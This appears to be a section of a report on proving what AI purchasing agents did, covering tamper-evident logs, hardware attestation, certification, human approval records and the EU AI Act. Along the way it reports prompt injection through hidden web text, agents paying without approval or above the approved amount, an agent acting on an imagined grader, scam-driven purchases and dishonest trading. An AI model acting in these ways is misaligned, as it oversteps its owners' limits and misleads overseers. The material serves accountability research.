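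Ordinary software logs make poor evidence because the company that keeps them can edit them. Mandato, Racioppi's system for enforcing mandates, includes a log designed for disputes. Its proxy writes one record per decision:

*r*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ↓, *M*ᵢʳᵉᶠ, *δ*ᵢ, *π*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the time and *c*ᵢ↓ is the agent's request, with hashes in place of sensitive values. *M*ᵢʳᵉᶠ identifies the mandates that applied, *δ*ᵢ is the decision, and *π*ᵢ contains the result of each individual check, such as whether 40 euros was below the limit. The last item links the record to the one before:

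*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ⁻ʰ)

*H* is a hash function, ∥ joins the two pieces of data, and *r*ᵢ⁻ʰ is the record without its own hash. If Tuesday's second order is record 57 and Alder later deletes or changes it, the hashes in record 58 and every later record will no longer match.

The chain alone does not stop Alder from cheating. Calculating hashes requires no secret, so Alder could change record 57 and recalculate everything that follows. Mandato therefore periodically combines a batch of records into a Merkle tree, and seals and timestamps the root, which Racioppi calls a checkpoint. If the agent placed the order at 3:20 and the next checkpoint has a qualified timestamp from 4:00, any change Alder makes to the record after 4:00 will cause a mismatch that an auditor can detect without trusting Alder.

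Between 3:20 and 4:00, however, Alder could still remove the record or write a false one. Racioppi acknowledges this and suggests more frequent checkpoints or a second signature from someone else. Timestamps alone also would not stop Alder from keeping two versions of the log, having both timestamped, and later producing whichever one suits it. This would be harder if Alder immediately sent every checkpoint to its auditor or its larger suppliers, because only one version could match the checkpoints they received.

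A sealed log has therefore not been altered since it was sealed, but it may already have been false or incomplete. The same is true of qualified electronic ledgers, which the 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation introduced. Their records are presumed to be intact and in the correct order, but not to be true.

The hashes in place of sensitive values are useful in a dispute between two companies. Alder can reveal the details of its order from Cedar and prove that they match the log, without disclosing what it bought from others. It should combine each value with a random number before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone with the log could work out an amount between 1 and 100 euros by hashing every amount in that range and comparing the results.

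If only payments pass through the proxy, record 57 shows an ordinary purchase that the mandate allowed, and the log contains no sign of manipulation. If Alder also sends the agent's web browsing through the proxy and keeps the results, the log will contain the hidden text shortly before the order. This is much better evidence, although it does not prove that the text caused the purchase. Alder could test that by running the agent many times with the text and many times without it. If the agent bought the data again in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in one of 20 without it, few judges would doubt that the text caused the purchase. The test works only if the same model version is still available.

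A log that includes the agent's reasoning can also show concerns that its messages leave out. In 220 of the 492 *ScamWorld* runs in which the agent fell for the scam, it had mentioned a specific risk beforehand. In 164 of these, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages, so a log of messages alone would have missed it. However, Wu and colleagues treat the reasoning as the agent's stated explanation, not as an established cause of its behaviour, and they could use only the reasoning that each model made available.

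Racioppi still has to test whether every request has a record when parts of the system fail, and how long an outsider needs to verify a log of a million records.

### Attesting the code that is running

Aviv and colleagues list several threats in which the software behind a payment is not the software the company meant to use. Someone may have substituted another model, an update may have changed the agent's instructions, or nobody may be able to tell which build is running. AP2 does not reliably link the model and its instructions to the transaction.

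Hardware attestation can narrow this gap. It relies on a processor with a built-in secret key, and in simplified form works like this:

1. When the server starts the agent, the processor calculates a hash of the program, its instructions and any model file it loads.
2. Cedar sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the hash together with the random number.
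4. Cedar checks the signature through the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

Alder could put its qualified seal on the list. The seal would then show that Alder approved this version, and the attestation would show that a genuine chip had loaded it.

If Alder uses a model on the developer's servers, as many companies do, Alder's processor can attest only the program that sends the questions, and the developer would have to attest the model separately. As with a seal on the agent's files, the hash does not cover what the agent reads later, so attested code can still be manipulated, and both of Tuesday's orders would have had the same attestation.

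An attestation is also harder to trust if the computer is in Alder's own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server extract attestation keys using equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. Cedar would be safer relying on an attestation from a large data centre that Alder cannot enter than on one from Alder's office.

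### Certifying the agent

An independent certifier could vouch for some of the agent's properties. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates might state which tools an agent can use, how capable it is after any changes since training, how much it may do without human involvement, and how it handles sensitive information. Sellers could refuse agents without suitable certificates, which would give operators a reason to use safer agents.

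An auditor can inspect the agent's list of tools in an afternoon, but certifying how the agent will behave is much harder. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate creates a false sense of security if nobody can technically guarantee what it certifies.

Test results can give a rough estimate of how often an agent makes errors. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors in the 80 payment tasks that Chen and colleagues set them. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%. If Alder's 125 monthly purchases were like the test tasks, that would mean up to four or five errors a month. Most of Alder's purchases are probably easier than the test tasks, but a fraudster may invent a trick that no test included.

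Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. During the development of *Bank-World*, Gemini 4 Argon split a $204 credit into two because it assumed an evaluator wanted to see two deposits. The split did no harm, but it was based on an imagined grading rule rather than the customer's instructions.

A certificate can become outdated as soon as Alder changes the agent's instructions. The certificate should include the hash of the version the certifier tested, so Cedar can compare it with a hardware attestation. Otherwise, Alder could run a different agent from the one that was certified.

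A certifier may also skip the checks it claims to make. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies and often did not carry out its stated checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate. Because certifiers can fail in this way, eIDAS requires qualified providers to undergo audits and official supervision. That supervision covers how they identify companies, but the Regulation has no qualified service for certifying an AI agent's behaviour.

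### Records of human approval

Human review of an order is probably the easiest of the open facts to document. An employee can sign the hash of the order with a qualified signature, and a timestamp can prove that they signed before the payment. If the review takes two minutes and the employee's time costs 30 euros an hour, each approval costs one euro, which would be 125 euros a month for Alder.

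The approval must match the payment exactly. In *Bank-World*, agents had to request approval through a queue before certain transactions. Rupawalla audited nine tasks with this requirement and found that the agents paid without prior approval, or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of the 255 attempts that got as far as a payment. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon saw that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800, although only $43,650 had been approved. Grok 4.7 made no such error in 67 attempts.

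An approval queue is not enough if the agent can pay without it. A program outside the agent has to hold each payment until it finds a valid approval for the same amount and seller. A record that the approval queue existed does not prove that a particular payment went through it.

Even a genuine approval proves only that somebody agreed to what was on the screen. The customer in the camera example approved the $80 limit because the merchant's explanation seemed reasonable. An employee who receives 125 similar requests a month will probably stop reading them. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to decide and how often they abandon a request, which would help distinguish real reviews from routine clicks. Alder would do better to ask for approval only for unusual purchases, such as a second order for the same file.

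Mandato also lets the company approve an action afterwards. The system adds a new signed record and leaves the old one unchanged. The new record can settle whether Alder accepts a purchase, but it must not be used later as evidence that someone reviewed the purchase in advance. The timestamps should show that the approval came after the purchase.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that develop or use such systems generally have to keep these logs for at least six months.

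Under the original Act, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to the amending law on 29 June. The negotiated dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

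Alder's purchasing agent would probably not be covered even then. Annex III includes recruitment and the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness, but not the purchase of market data. An agent that decided which consumers could buy on credit might well be high-risk.

Where the duty does apply, it does not require the company to seal or timestamp its logs, or to show them to a seller. A log that satisfies Article 12 could therefore be poor evidence in a dispute. Cedar would do better to agree with Alder in advance on which records Alder will keep and when Cedar may see them.

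### Whether identification makes agents behave better

One could argue that Cedar does not need to know any of this, because if the seal identifies Alder and Alder has to pay for its agent's mistakes, Alder will make sure the agent behaves. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that attributing an agent's actions to a person or company can discourage misuse.

The argument has some force, because operators can do a lot to prevent mistakes, and a company that pays for them has a good reason to do so. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every repeated charge and Opus 5.5 paid none, so an operator could have avoided these payments by switching models. In *ScamWorld*, a one-sentence warning about scams reduced successful deception by 24 percentage points, although task completion on legitimate sites also fell by 3 points.

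No published experiment seems to have compared the agents of identified operators with those of anonymous ones. The closest evidence comes from *BazaarBench*, which varied the operator's intentions. When instructions to exploit other traders were added, the share of tested sellers' deals that went through with an unavailable or misdescribed item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while for GPT-5.5 it hardly changed. If the threat of liability persuaded every dishonest operator to go back to ordinary instructions, the overall rate would fall only to 15.4%.

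The same study suggests that fraud becomes less attractive when buyers check the goods. Agents earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 under dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues recalculated these earnings assuming that buyers who inspected a misdescribed item would notice and refuse it. The averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18, so dishonesty brought in only 53 cents more. This supports deterrence in general, but the deterrent was inspection, and the simulation did not test whether identifying the operator would have the same effect.

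Identification also adds little where the operator already bears the loss. Alder wasted its own 40 euros on Tuesday afternoon and would have wanted to prevent that even without a seal. The seal gives Alder a new reason to be careful mainly when the harm falls on others, for example if its agent orders on credit and Alder does not pay. Liability does not deter a shell company with no money, or a thief who uses Alder's key. Alder's management cannot supervise an agent it does not know about, and Blycha and colleagues believe that agents are already in use at most organisations without official approval.

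The agent bears no loss and shows little sign of responding to the stakes. When Wu and colleagues told agents that their payments were real and irreversible, the rate of deception changed by only one percentage point. Liability can affect the agent's behaviour only if the operator changes something, such as the agent's model, instructions or limits.

Even if the threat of liability made operators more careful, Cedar could not tell from a valid seal whether a particular order had been manipulated. Suppose that outsiders had manipulated 20 of every 1,000 orders and that operators' extra care halved the number. Cedar would still receive ten manipulated orders in every 1,000, all with valid seals.
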